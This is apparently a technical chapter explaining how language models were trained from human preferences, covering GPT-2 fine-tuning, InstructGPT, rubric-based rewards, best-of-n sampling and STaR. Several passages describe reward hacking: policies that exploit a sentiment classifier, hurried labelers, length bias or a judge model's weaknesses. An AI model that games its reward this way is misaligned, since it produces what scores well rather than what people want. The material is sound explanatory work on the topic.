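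The researchers trained the reward model on each comparison only once, because further passes over so few labels risked overfitting, which means memorizing the examples instead of learning what they have in common. They also tried making the reward model and the policy share one network, hoping this would keep the reward model strong enough to resist exploitation by the policy. This failed because there were at most 60,000 labels for the reward and 2 million training outputs for the policy, and the shared network could not stay good at both tasks without many passes over the labels. They kept two separate networks, both starting from GPT-2's parameters.

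Before using human labelers, the researchers tested this step with simulated choices. They used the sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews to score the continuations, counted the highest-scoring one as the choice, and trained the reward model on those choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, a policy trained with the reward model scored nearly as high on the classifier as a policy trained with the classifier directly.

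### PPO on text

An episode is one prompt and one output, and each run used 2 million episodes. REINFORCE gets a single update from each batch of outputs, because its formula holds only for text written by the current model, and the update changes the model. PPO takes several updates from each batch and limits how far they can go. For each token it computes the ratio

u = p(token) / p_old(token)

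where p_old is the probability that the policy gave the token when it wrote it and p is the probability after the updates so far. With A for the token's advantage, PPO maximizes the average over tokens of

min( u × A, clip(u, 0.8, 1.2) × A )

where clip replaces u with the nearest value between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it, and its advantage is positive. Raising the probability to 0.12 increases the objective, but raising it further adds nothing, so this token stops pushing. If the advantage is negative, the push stops at 0.08. The minimum matters when a probability has moved the wrong way. If a good token has fallen to 0.05, the unclipped term is the smaller one, and training can still bring the token back up.

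The advantage comes from an extra output of the policy network, called the value head, which estimates at each point in the text how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage is how far the result exceeded that estimate. The researchers did not discount the reward model's final score, so it counts as much for the first token as for the last.

The researchers made four updates from each batch. A batch held 1,024 episodes for continuations and 512 for summaries, so a continuation run had about 7,800 updates and a summarization run about 15,600. PPO limits how much the policy changes within each batch, but thousands of small changes can still add up, and only the KL penalty limits the policy's total distance from GPT-2.

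For the continuations judged by people, the researchers chose that distance in advance: 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. Since a fixed β did not guarantee a particular distance, a controller adjusted β during training:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

With a target of 10 nats and a measured KL of 11, e is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. With a measured KL of 15, e would be 0.5, but the limit caps it at 0.2 and β rises by 2%. At that maximum rate, β takes 35 adjustments to double. At a KL of 10 nats, a continuation sampled from the policy is typically about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference. Over 24 tokens, that is a factor of about 1.5 per token, so the policy can reach 10 nats by slightly shifting many word choices. For the summaries, the researchers fixed β at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for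 Reddit posts.

A small part of the reward came from a rule. To make the continuations easier to judge, the program showed labelers only those with a period between the 16th and 24th tokens and cut them off at that period. In PPO training, a continuation without such a period received a fixed reward of −1 instead of the reward model's score, which is one standard deviation below GPT-2's average on the rescaled reward. Summaries without a line break between the 55th and 75th tokens received the same penalty.

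### Labels collected before or during training

In the simplest schedule, which the researchers call offline, they collect all the labels on the original GPT-2's outputs, train the reward model once and then train the policy. The weakness is that the reward model learns from the original GPT-2's text but has to score the policy's text, which becomes steadily less like the original's during training.

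In the online schedule, labelers also judge outputs from the policy as it changes, and the reward model starts again from GPT-2 and retrains on all the labels so far, 19 times in the course of a run. The number of labels required before episode n is

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × [1 − (1 − n / 2,000,000)²]

with N₀ the labels collected before the run and N the final total. The formula asks for most labels early. Halfway through the episodes, three quarters of the additional labels must be in, and the run pauses if they are late. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the company's post about the work, gives a typical delay of about 30 minutes between generating an output and receiving the label.

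That speed made quality control difficult. Scale mixed in test questions on which several trusted labelers had agreed, and removed labelers who did badly on them. But all the test questions used text from the original GPT-2, so as the policy's outputs changed, labelers could in principle tell which questions were tests. And by the time Scale identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. The researchers concluded that the best arrangement is a compromise in which they collect a large batch of labels, train the reward model and the policy on it, then collect the next batch from the new policy.

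### Continuations: 5,000 choices

Labelers preferred the model trained with 5,000 offline comparisons over untuned GPT-2 on 88% of excerpts for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Each figure comes from 1,024 excerpts, each judged by majority vote of three labelers.

More labels made little difference. The model trained on 5,000 comparisons won 48% of the time against one trained on 20,000 for sentiment, and 47% for descriptiveness. Collecting labels online, while the model trained, brought no clear gain either. The offline model won 50% of the time against the online one for sentiment, and 48% for descriptiveness. The researchers suggest that style needs little data because GPT-2 has already learned most of what the reward model must detect. Earlier work at OpenAI had found that a network trained only to predict text can learn to classify sentiment from very few labeled examples.

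The experiment cannot settle how few labels are enough. The researchers count 2,500 as enough for sentiment, but a descriptiveness model with 2,500 did badly. They attribute this to chance in the RL run, although they had no estimate of how much results vary between runs and left out error bars for that reason.

For the sentiment task, the researchers also trained a policy with an automatic reward, the Amazon review classifier. Labelers preferred the policy trained on human choices in 77% of cases, and the printed samples suggest why. In a tense scene between characters called Gunnar and Ailia, the classifier's policy continues with "I love this. I love this whole room," while the policy trained on human choices has Gunnar smile at Ailia and wait for her to smile back. The classifier's policy also ends a passage about a local politician by recommending the story to the reader. Its continuations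 contain sentences from product reviews, and the classifier could not detect that they don't belong in a novel.

Seven of the nine sentiment samples printed for this policy contain a smile, including all three endings to a scene where the characters walk up to the counter of a police station. None of the nine samples from untuned GPT-2 contains one. The policy's text is fluent and fits the scene, but it repeatedly uses smiles to sound happy. Although nine samples are few, this repetition looks like a mild form of the collapse that a reward tends to produce.

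The people who judged the final models came from the same pool as those whose choices trained the reward model, so a policy can score well in these comparisons by learning the labelers' habits. The researchers call this kind of evaluation "perilous". The danger is small for cheerfulness, because a reader can check the samples, but it turned out to be serious for the summaries.

### Summaries: 60,000 choices

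For the summarization tasks, GPT-2 received up to 500 tokens of an article or post, followed by "TL;DR:", and wrote a summary of up to 75 tokens. The main models learned from 60,000 comparisons collected during training. Their training used articles and posts from the datasets but none of the accompanying human-written summaries.

The researchers compared the model trained only on reward with several alternatives, including supervised fine-tuning on the human summaries, and supervised fine-tuning followed by the same reward training. The simplest alternative, lead-3, copies the first three sentences of the source. Each cell in this table gives the Reddit figure first and the news figure second. The last column shows how often labelers preferred the model trained only on reward. ROUGE is the average of three versions of the word-overlap score.

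| Summary from | Sentences not in the source | Accurate, out of 30 | ROUGE | Reward-only model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96.3% / 91.7% | 6 / 6 | 10.6 / 20.6 | 96% / 91% |
| Supervised | 96.9% / 83.6% | 8 / 19 | 11.9 / 31.1 | 97% / 80% |
| Supervised, then reward | 94.0% / 69.6% | 11 / 20 | 12.5 / 31.6 | 80% / 74% |
| Reward only | 29.0% / 2.5% | 26 / 29 | 11.2 / 28.7 | – |
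| Lead-3 | none | – | 11.8 / 31.6 | 45% / 40% |
| Human reference | 98.9% / 96.7% | – | – | 96% / 84% |

Labelers preferred the reward-only model's summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But they preferred lead-3's summaries to the model's, even though lead-3 uses no neural network.

The summarization model had learned to copy, although nothing in the network's design favors copying. It copied 71% of its sentences whole from the source on Reddit and 98% on news. But it skipped some openings. One Reddit post begins with a remark about having meant to leave a comment on YouTube, and the model's summary leaves that out and starts at "I am a musician myself". Summaries began with the first three words of the source in 28.3% of Reddit cases and 77.6% of news cases, but in only 0.2% and 1.4% when the source opened with a greeting or a label such as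 "Winner:". Untuned GPT-2 also avoids such openings, so the researchers could not tell whether the reward had taught the model to skip them.

Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset for statements that the source didn't support. For the model that copied, 26 were accurate on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 6 on each for untuned GPT-2. The supervised models paraphrased, and often introduced errors by swapping names or merging sentences into false statements. Supervised training followed by reward gave the best ROUGE scores in the table, but only 11 of its 30 Reddit summaries were accurate. The sample was small, and the people checking had built the models and could presumably recognize the copying, but the gap between 26 and 11 is too wide to be chance.

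The evidence for using 60,000 labels is weaker than the evidence for copying. Labelers preferred the 60,000-label model to one trained on 30,000 in only 40% of Reddit cases, and to one trained on 15,000 in only 47% of news cases. If more labels helped, both figures should be above 50%. There is stronger evidence for collecting labels online. The online model beat the offline one in 64% of Reddit cases (the paper's introduction says 71%) and 65% of news cases, and its average ROUGE score on news was 3 points higher. The researchers warn that much of the ROUGE gain could be noise, because it was too expensive to repeat runs with human labelers to check.

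### Why the labelers preferred copies

One of the researchers' two explanations is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They had told labelers to penalize false statements but had not told them to penalize copying. Untuned GPT-2 sometimes copied a sentence. Because the copy was true, a labeler picked it, and training then made copying more likely.

This explains how the copying started, but not why labelers preferred lead-3 to the human references for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. The researchers read the references and found them accurate and better than lead-3 at conveying the main message. They think the labelers were in a hurry and took a shortcut, which OpenAI describes as "if the summary copies, then select it." A labeler has to read the source carefully to check whether a paraphrase is true, but can recognize a copied sentence at a glance.

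How often people agreed gives some further evidence. Scale sent 5% of all comparisons to five labelers each, and two of the researchers later judged 100 of these for each of two tasks. Each comparison had four options, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time.

| Who agreed on the best of four | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
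| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers, but its table gives these figures for agreement between two labelers. On sentiment, labelers agreed with the researchers at least as often as with one another, as one would expect if everyone were aiming at the same thing and the labelers were less careful. On summaries, they agreed with one another more than with the researchers, as if they shared a criterion that the researchers did not. The evidence is thin, because the researchers' figures have a margin of about 5 points and these comparisons contained only text from untuned GPT-2, which copies little. But it is more consistent with the shortcut than with carelessness alone, which would lower agreement of every kind.

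Labelers may also have had good reason for some of their preference over human references, at least on Reddit. A Reddit reference is whatever the poster wrote after "TL;DR", and the one for the musician's post is "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A labeler who prefers three sentences copied from the post isn't necessarily being careless. News references are written by professionals, so the 84% preference there is harder to justify.

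In either case the reward model learned to predict the labelers' choices, and the policy learned to write what they would choose, as intended. The problem was the choices themselves, which a better RL algorithm or a larger network would have reproduced just as faithfully. The researchers named data quality as the limiting factor. Besides collecting labels in batches, they proposed asking for something less ambiguous than an overall preference, such as a description of what is wrong with a summary or a suggested correction. Such labels are less ambiguous because two people who disagree about a summary's worst fault may still agree that each has found a real one.

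### The reversed sign

One failed run shows the separate effects of the reward and the KL penalty. While reorganizing the code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. The program normally maximizes r − β ln(p/p₀). Flipping the sign of this whole expression usually produces gibberish, because the policy is rewarded for moving away from the language model as well as for low scores. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so that term was reversed twice and kept its original sign. The policy was therefore trained to maximize −r − β ln(p/p₀), which pushed it toward the lowest scores the reward model could give while still penalizing departures from natural language.

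The instructions had told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The model soon wrote only such text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep while it trained and noticed only after it finished. They call the result remarkable because the output was "not gibberish but maximally bad".

The formula for the optimal policy predicts this. In the earlier example, texts A, B and C had rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and base probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. With the reward's sign flipped and β = 1, the optimum gives A, the worst text, a probability of 0.77 and C less than 0.01. Flipping the sign doesn't change the penalty, which still keeps the policy near text that GPT-2 might have written. Because GPT-2 learned from millions of web pages, that includes a lot of text nobody wants. A KL penalty therefore helps keep text fluent, but it discourages offensive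 text only to the extent that the base model was already unlikely to write it.

The bug also shows that the reward model had learned which outputs to avoid as well as which to prefer, so changing one sign could steer training towards the worst ones. The researchers suggested an organizational safeguard, modeled on the cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line. It would have let any labeler halt the training run.

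### Attempts by others

OpenAI released some of the human labels and its code for the offline version, but only for the smallest GPT-2. Hugging Face rebuilt the continuation tasks in 2023, and its learning curves nearly matched those of the original code. Part of OpenAI's data had been lost or corrupted by then, so the team substituted similar datasets. It also had to rent a specific type of cloud machine because the original code failed on everything else the team tried. The reconstruction shows that the training procedure is reproducible given OpenAI's labels, but the team collected no new human judgments and so did not test the 88% and 86% figures.

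Gwern Branwen had begun trying the method on new judgments much earlier, within months of the release. He trained GPT-2 to write tunes in a text notation and rated the results by ear, alternating between rating and training until he had about 7,400 ratings, more than the 5,000 that had been enough for cheerful prose. He then compared tunes from the reward-trained model with tunes from the ordinary one, without knowing which was which, and preferred the reward-trained model's tune in 93 of 210 comparisons. If the two models were equally good, the expected number would be 105, with a standard deviation of about 7. The result is therefore compatible with no effect or a slight loss, but it rules out an improvement anywhere near the one OpenAI reported for style.

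Branwen thought the training had reduced the repetition that spoiled many of GPT-2's tunes, but he judged the overall improvement no greater than a larger model, cleaner training data or stricter selection of samples could provide. He also thought PPO was a wasteful way to use a reward model, because it uses only the score. The reward model is a differentiable network, so its gradients could in principle show how to change a tune to improve its score. However, gradients can't pass through the sampling of tokens, whether the model is writing tunes or prose.

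The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Branwen used a much smaller network than OpenAI's 774-million-parameter model, with a correspondingly small reward model. A tune is also far longer than a 24-token continuation, so one score at the end gives less information about which notes were at fault. The difference in tasks may matter most. GPT-2 had already been trained on countless web pages that expressed sentiment, and a few thousand choices were enough to identify sentiment as the target. It is unknown whether a network trained on tunes contains anything similar for "good music". If it does not, the reward model has to learn what makes music good from the ratings alone.

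## Learned rewards on larger models: summaries and instructions

In 2019, GPT-2 learned to summarize by copying sentences because hurried labelers chose copies. OpenAI returned to summarization a year later with larger models and far more careful labeling. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models whose summaries labelers preferred to human-written ones, and this time the labelers' judgments matched the researchers'. In 2022, OpenAI applied the method to instructions of all kinds and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Both projects also trained models on examples alone, and comparing the two kinds of model helps estimate what the reward added.

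### Repairing the labels

Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches between training runs, as the 2019 team had recommended, which left time to check the labelers' work. The final dataset contained 64,832 comparisons.

OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary. New labelers practiced on a shared set and, for some pairs, saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before comparing two summaries, and without having seen the post, labelers wrote down what each one seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who knew the post would miss. The researchers drew between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions from a common pool so that they could compare labelers, and they dismissed the weakest.

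Labelers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Random choice would give 50%. The 77% comes from pairs written by one small supervised model. Across the whole training set, labelers agreed with researchers on an estimated 73% of pairs. In 2019, labelers had agreed with researchers on Reddit summaries much less often than researchers agreed with each other.

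The team also changed the task by training only on Reddit posts and keeping only those whose human summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length. It didn't train on news because copying an article's first three sentences works so well as a summary. To find out why, the researchers examined 143 news articles. In 20 of them, labelers had rated the copied opening at least 3 points higher than the human reference on a 7-point scale. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article, probably because news sites write these "highlights" for readers who have already seen the headline. The labelers of 2019 may therefore have had better reasons to prefer copied news than researchers thought at the time.

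### A supervised start and a separate value network

Before using any reward, Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on the Reddit posters' own summaries. The result was the starting point for both the policy and the reward model, and the reference for the KL penalty. The best-liked summarizer of 2019 had skipped this fine-tuning. Supervised models paraphrase more, so starting from one probably made the policy less likely to end up copying.

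With two options per comparison instead of four, the reward model's loss from 2019 simplifies to

loss = −ln σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here y_w is the summary the labeler chose and y_l is the other one. A summary that scores 1 point higher than the other has a predicted 73% chance of being chosen, and one that scores 2 points higher has a predicted 88% chance.

In 2019 the reward model had its own network, but the value head, which estimates the reward still to come, was part of the policy network. Stiennon and colleagues moved the value estimate to a separate network, initialized from the reward model, so that updates to it early in training could not damage the policy. This used more memory but earned clearly higher reward in their comparison.

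### Summaries that people preferred

Labelers preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter reward-trained model to the posters' own 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a supervised model ten times that size. For the reward-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters, it was 70%, but that model had learned to write up to the length limit, and controlling for length lowers its figure to about 65%. Labelers gave 45% of its summaries 7 out of 7, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human references.

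Copying doesn't explain these results. Stiennon and colleagues measured how many of a summary's word pairs also occur in the post in the same order. The share was 46.0% for the reward-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters and 48.9% for its supervised counterpart, though at 1.3 billion parameters the reward-trained model copied slightly more. However, the reward model was biased toward longer summaries. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the better version higher only 63% or 66% of the time (the paper gives both figures), while people preferred it 76% of the time.

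The improvement carried over to news articles, although none of these models had been fine-tuned on news. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward-trained model's news summaries scored an average of 5.25 out of 7. The supervised Reddit model scored 4.41, the reference summaries 5.54 and the copied openings 6.23. Length matters here too, because the reward-trained model's summaries averaged 175 characters and the copied openings 475.

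The experiment by Stiennon and colleagues shows that training on human comparisons produced better summaries than the Reddit users wrote, but it can't separate the effect of the reward from that of better data. The supervised model imitated Reddit users, and a perfect imitator would win about half of its comparisons with them. The reward-trained models won more than half, but they had also learned from thousands of hours of work by trained labelers. A fair test would have required paying the same labelers to write summaries and training a supervised model on those, which Stiennon and colleagues could not afford.

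### InstructGPT in three stages

GPT-3 appeared in 2020 with up to 175 billion parameters. Like GPT-2, it was trained only to predict text. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it responded with three more writing assignments. This was a reasonable prediction, because one assignment often follows another on the web, but it was useless to someone who wanted a story.

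Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters in three stages:

| Stage | Training prompts | What labelers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | A written answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | Nothing |

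Customers of OpenAI's online test interface wrote all the prompts for PPO and most of those for the reward model. Labelers wrote most of the prompts for the first stage, because customers rarely gave plain instructions to a model that could not follow them. The labelers were about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Ranking K answers produces K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. At first the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass because the same answer appeared up to eight times. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update solved this. The researchers used one reward model with 6 billion parameters for all three policies, since training one with 175 billion was sometimes unstable. They then ran PPO for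 256,000 episodes, with the supervised model as the reference for the KL penalty (β = 0.02).

### The alignment tax and the pretraining term

Training with PPO lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax, a loss of ability that comes from training a model to do what its users intend. They worried that a large loss would give developers a reason to use untuned models.

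Their remedy was to continue pretraining during RL. The full objective, which training maximizes, is

E[ r(x, y) − β ln( p(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ ln p(z) ]

where x is a customer's prompt, y is the policy's answer, p_SFT is the supervised model and z is a text from GPT-3's pretraining data. The last term is the ordinary next-token objective. At each step the program computes one gradient from the rewarded answers and another from the pretraining texts, multiplies the second by γ = 27.8 and adds the two. It used eight pretraining texts for every episode, which doubled the training time. Paulus and colleagues had also combined reward with prediction in 2017, but their network predicted reference summaries for the task it was learning. The texts in InstructGPT's extra term have nothing to do with the customer's prompt and serve only to maintain what the model already knew.

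The table gives results for the models with 175 billion parameters. In each cell, the first number is the score with worked examples in the prompt, and the second is the score without them. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, SQuADv2 tests reading comprehension, and DROP tests counting or arithmetic with facts from a passage.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO with pretraining term |
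|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.1 / 78.1 | 74.1 / 75.3 | 75.9 / 74.3 | 82.0 / 80.7 |
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 / 64.3 | 65.9 / 57.7 | 52.0 / 43.7 | 69.9 / 59.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 / 27.5 | 35.9 / 15.8 | 27.8 / 13.1 | 33.3 / 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 / 38.9 | 35.1 / 36.9 | 26.6 / 24.2 | 36.8 / 34.3 |

When the prompt included examples, the pretraining term recovered all of the lost performance on HellaSwag and SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation. Without examples, it recovered over two thirds of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and translation, but only 15% on DROP.

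Some of the losses came from supervised training rather than reward. On DROP without examples, the supervised model had already lost 11.7 of the 14.5 points. On translation without examples, supervised training lowered the score by 2 points and PPO lowered it by nearly 13 more. This division is approximate because the PPO runs started from a different supervised model than the one in the table. Their starting model had made two passes over the demonstrations instead of 16, with some pretraining text mixed in.

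On the smallest model, Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty in place of the pretraining term, with the pretrained GPT-3 as the reference. The reward dropped sharply, and even at β = 2, a hundred times the usual value, the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 did not fully recover. This is probably because the penalty applies only to the policy's answers to customers' prompts, which leaves the model's behavior on other kinds of text largely free to change. The pretraining term covers a much wider range of text and barely affected the labelers' ratings. But its protection weakened when the researchers trained the smallest model for twice as long, and the scores on both tests fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

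### What reward added to the demonstrations

Labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. This drop shows that a good prompt alone could provide part of the gain. The comparisons measure the combined effect of training on demonstrations and reward.

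InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time against the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, the comparison that comes closest to isolating the effect of reward. The supervised model was a strong baseline. It had learned from answers written by contractors on the same team as those who ranked answers for the reward model, rather than by Reddit users, and the researchers had picked its final version by its score from the reward model. But InstructGPT also used 33,207 ranking tasks on top of the demonstrations, and Ouyang and colleagues did not test what a similar amount of work on further demonstrations would have achieved. The 73.4% therefore measures the value of adding both rankings and a reward, which required extra labeling.

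The demonstrations accounted for a good part of the lead over GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. The resulting models won only 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons against the supervised model, which was trained on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations. The public tasks were largely classification and short questions, while customers mostly wanted writing and ideas.

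Reward made a larger difference to truthfulness. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, an automatic grader rated 25% of answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as both true and informative, 27% from the supervised model, 75% after PPO and 69% after PPO with the pretraining term. The gap was smaller when the prompt told the models to say "I have no comment" if unsure, at 26% for the supervised model and 49% for InstructGPT. Reward may have helped more than supervised training because demonstrations show only good answers, while rankings also identify bad ones, which training can then make less likely.

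OpenAI's researchers had warned in 2019 about letting the same people train and judge a model. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group of labelers who had supplied no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. But training also gave the model habits that the researchers trace to their own instructions. For example, they had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain matters. When InstructGPT was asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved.

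The computing cost was small. Training the 175-billion InstructGPT took under 2% of the computation that had gone into pretraining GPT-3.

### Rewards from written criteria

InstructGPT's labelers also answered yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it made up facts, but the reward model learned only from their rankings. By 2026, researchers were building rewards directly from such questions. They wrote a rubric, or list of criteria, for a prompt and had another language model check an answer against it.

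*Autorubric* (2026) describes a small run of this kind. It used 402 prompts, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria written by experts, and a Gemini model as the judge. If all criteria counted equally, meeting five out of seven would earn a reward of 0.71. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass over the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then declined. Judging the whole run cost about $12. When the researchers had a different model grade fresh answers, it also showed an improvement, but the result was inconclusive, so part of the gain may be specific to the first judge.

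Expert-written rubrics are expensive, and models can write them too, but often do so badly. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), from Meta, lists the usual faults: criteria that miss important qualities, mix several into one, reward the worse answer or repeat each other. Its method splits broad criteria into narrower ones, removes misleading and redundant ones, and gives overlapping ones less weight. Training with these rubrics raised the reward by up to 160% for a small Qwen model, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier rubrics. The gains also carried over to two separate tests, which is better evidence than a higher reward on the method's own rubrics.

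Human comparisons can still enter the process. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites several projects that extract criteria from pairs of answers in which one is marked better. In other systems, models also supply the judgments. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a reward model to apply rubrics. Several frontier models grade the same answers, and their median grade for each criterion becomes the training label.

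Evidence that such rewards work comes mostly from small open models. *RubricArmor* (2026) trained three Qwen models with GRPO on rubrics for 2,000 user queries. With every rubric generator it tried, the trained models did better than the originals on two tests graded by GPT-4.1. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on health questions with machine-written rubrics and tested it on 500 new questions with rubrics written by experts. The expert rubrics are a stricter check on the machine-written criteria, but the same Gemini model did the grading in both training and the final test, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's weaknesses could still score well.

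## Using a reward without reinforcement learning

PPO, as Stiennon and colleagues ran it, keeps four networks in memory: the policy, its frozen reference, the reward model and the value network. The policy also has to generate new text throughout training. The goal is to move the policy towards the optimum p*, which multiplies each text's base probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Simpler procedures can reach p*, or something near it. They include picking the best of several outputs, training the model on good outputs, adjusting the network's internal state during generation, adding the reward to the text as a label, and fitting the policy directly to people's choices.

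### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n needs only a finished model and something that scores text. For each prompt, the program draws n outputs, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. The model stays as it was, but the user receives text from a different distribution. If no two texts have the same score, the probability that the program returns text y is

pₙ(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

where F(y) is the chance that a single output from the base model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores lower.

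In the earlier example, texts A, B and C had base probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 and rewards of 0, 1 and 3. With n = 16, the program returns C 81% of the time, B 19% of the time and A almost never. The average reward is 2.63 at a KL of 1.57 nats from the base model. The best possible policy at that KL, p* with a suitable β, has an average reward of 2.66, so best-of-16 earns only slightly less reward than the optimum.

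A simple formula limits how far best-of-n can move from the base model. Suppose the model almost never writes the same text twice. An output's rank among everything the model might write is then a random number u between 0 and 1, and the best of n outputs has rank u with density n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 16, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL, although several papers, including that of Stiennon and colleagues, had treated it as exact. In its counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true KL can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate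 if even the most likely output is so rare that n samples will almost never contain a duplicate, which is plausible for long texts.

The bound grows slowly with n, reaching 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. OpenAI allowed a KL of 10 nats for its cheerful continuations in 2019, and best-of-n would need at least 60,000 samples per continuation to reach that. But it rarely needs so large a KL. Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-n won more comparisons at a given KL than RL with a KL penalty. They also show that its win rate against the base model is at most n/(n + 1), or 94% at n = 16, because one more output from the base model has a 1 in n + 1 chance of beating all n samples.

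The main drawback is the compute needed to answer each question. A service that answers a million questions with best-of-16 has to generate and score 16 million answers. The method also can't return anything the base model doesn't write within n attempts.

### Filtering samples and training on them

A developer can avoid this running cost by training the model on its own best outputs. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, did this for questions with known answers. They started from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and gave it a prompt with about ten worked examples, in which a short written argument, or rationale, precedes the answer. The procedure then repeats four steps:

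1. The model writes a rationale and an answer for every training question.
2. The program keeps the rationales that led to the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program reveals the correct answer as a hint and asks for a new rationale. If this one reaches the answer, the program keeps it but deletes the hint.
4. Ordinary next-token training on the kept rationales produces the model for the next round.

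Each round of training restarts from the original GPT-J, which limits overfitting. Without the hints, the loop stalls because the model gets no training signal from questions it cannot solve.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the resulting model answered 72.5% correctly. GPT-J scored about 37% with worked examples in its prompt and 60% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. A fine-tuned model 30 times its size scored 73.0%. In arithmetic, the original model got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. After 16 rounds, accuracy reached 89.5% on sums of numbers with up to five digits.

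Zelikman and colleagues note that STaR is close to the simplest policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0, which also learns only from successes. Unlike that method, STaR takes many training steps on each batch of samples and makes only one attempt per question, always choosing the most likely token.

The filter checks only the answer, so on CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options, a worthless rationale followed by a guess still passes one time in five. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, describes it as an accuracy-first method that often makes calibration much worse. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

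If the reward is a score instead of a right answer, the filter can keep the best of several samples. SuperHF, the supervised method that Mukobi and colleagues propose in place of PPO, samples a batch of outputs (16, for example), has a reward model pick the best, takes one training step on it and repeats. This repetition is both powerful and risky. If a model learned each round's winners perfectly, two rounds of best-of-16 would equal one round of best-of-256, three rounds would equal best-of-4,096, and the model would soon write only its highest-scoring text. SuperHF takes much smaller steps and adds a KL penalty to the loss. The penalty is KL(p₀‖p), the reverse of the usual order, so it mainly penalizes the model for no longer writing things that the base model would write.

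Across a wide range of settings, reward rose in 85.4% of SuperHF's runs, compared with 15% of PPO's, and no SuperHF run diverged. Starting from an untuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, SuperHF raised the reward but PPO did not. However, GPT-4 judged the two methods' answers about equal, and SuperHF took longer to train, so its advantage in these experiments was mostly reliability. Mukobi and colleagues also report better calibration with SuperHF than with PPO, so filtered training doesn't always damage calibration.

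### Steering GPT-2 while it writes

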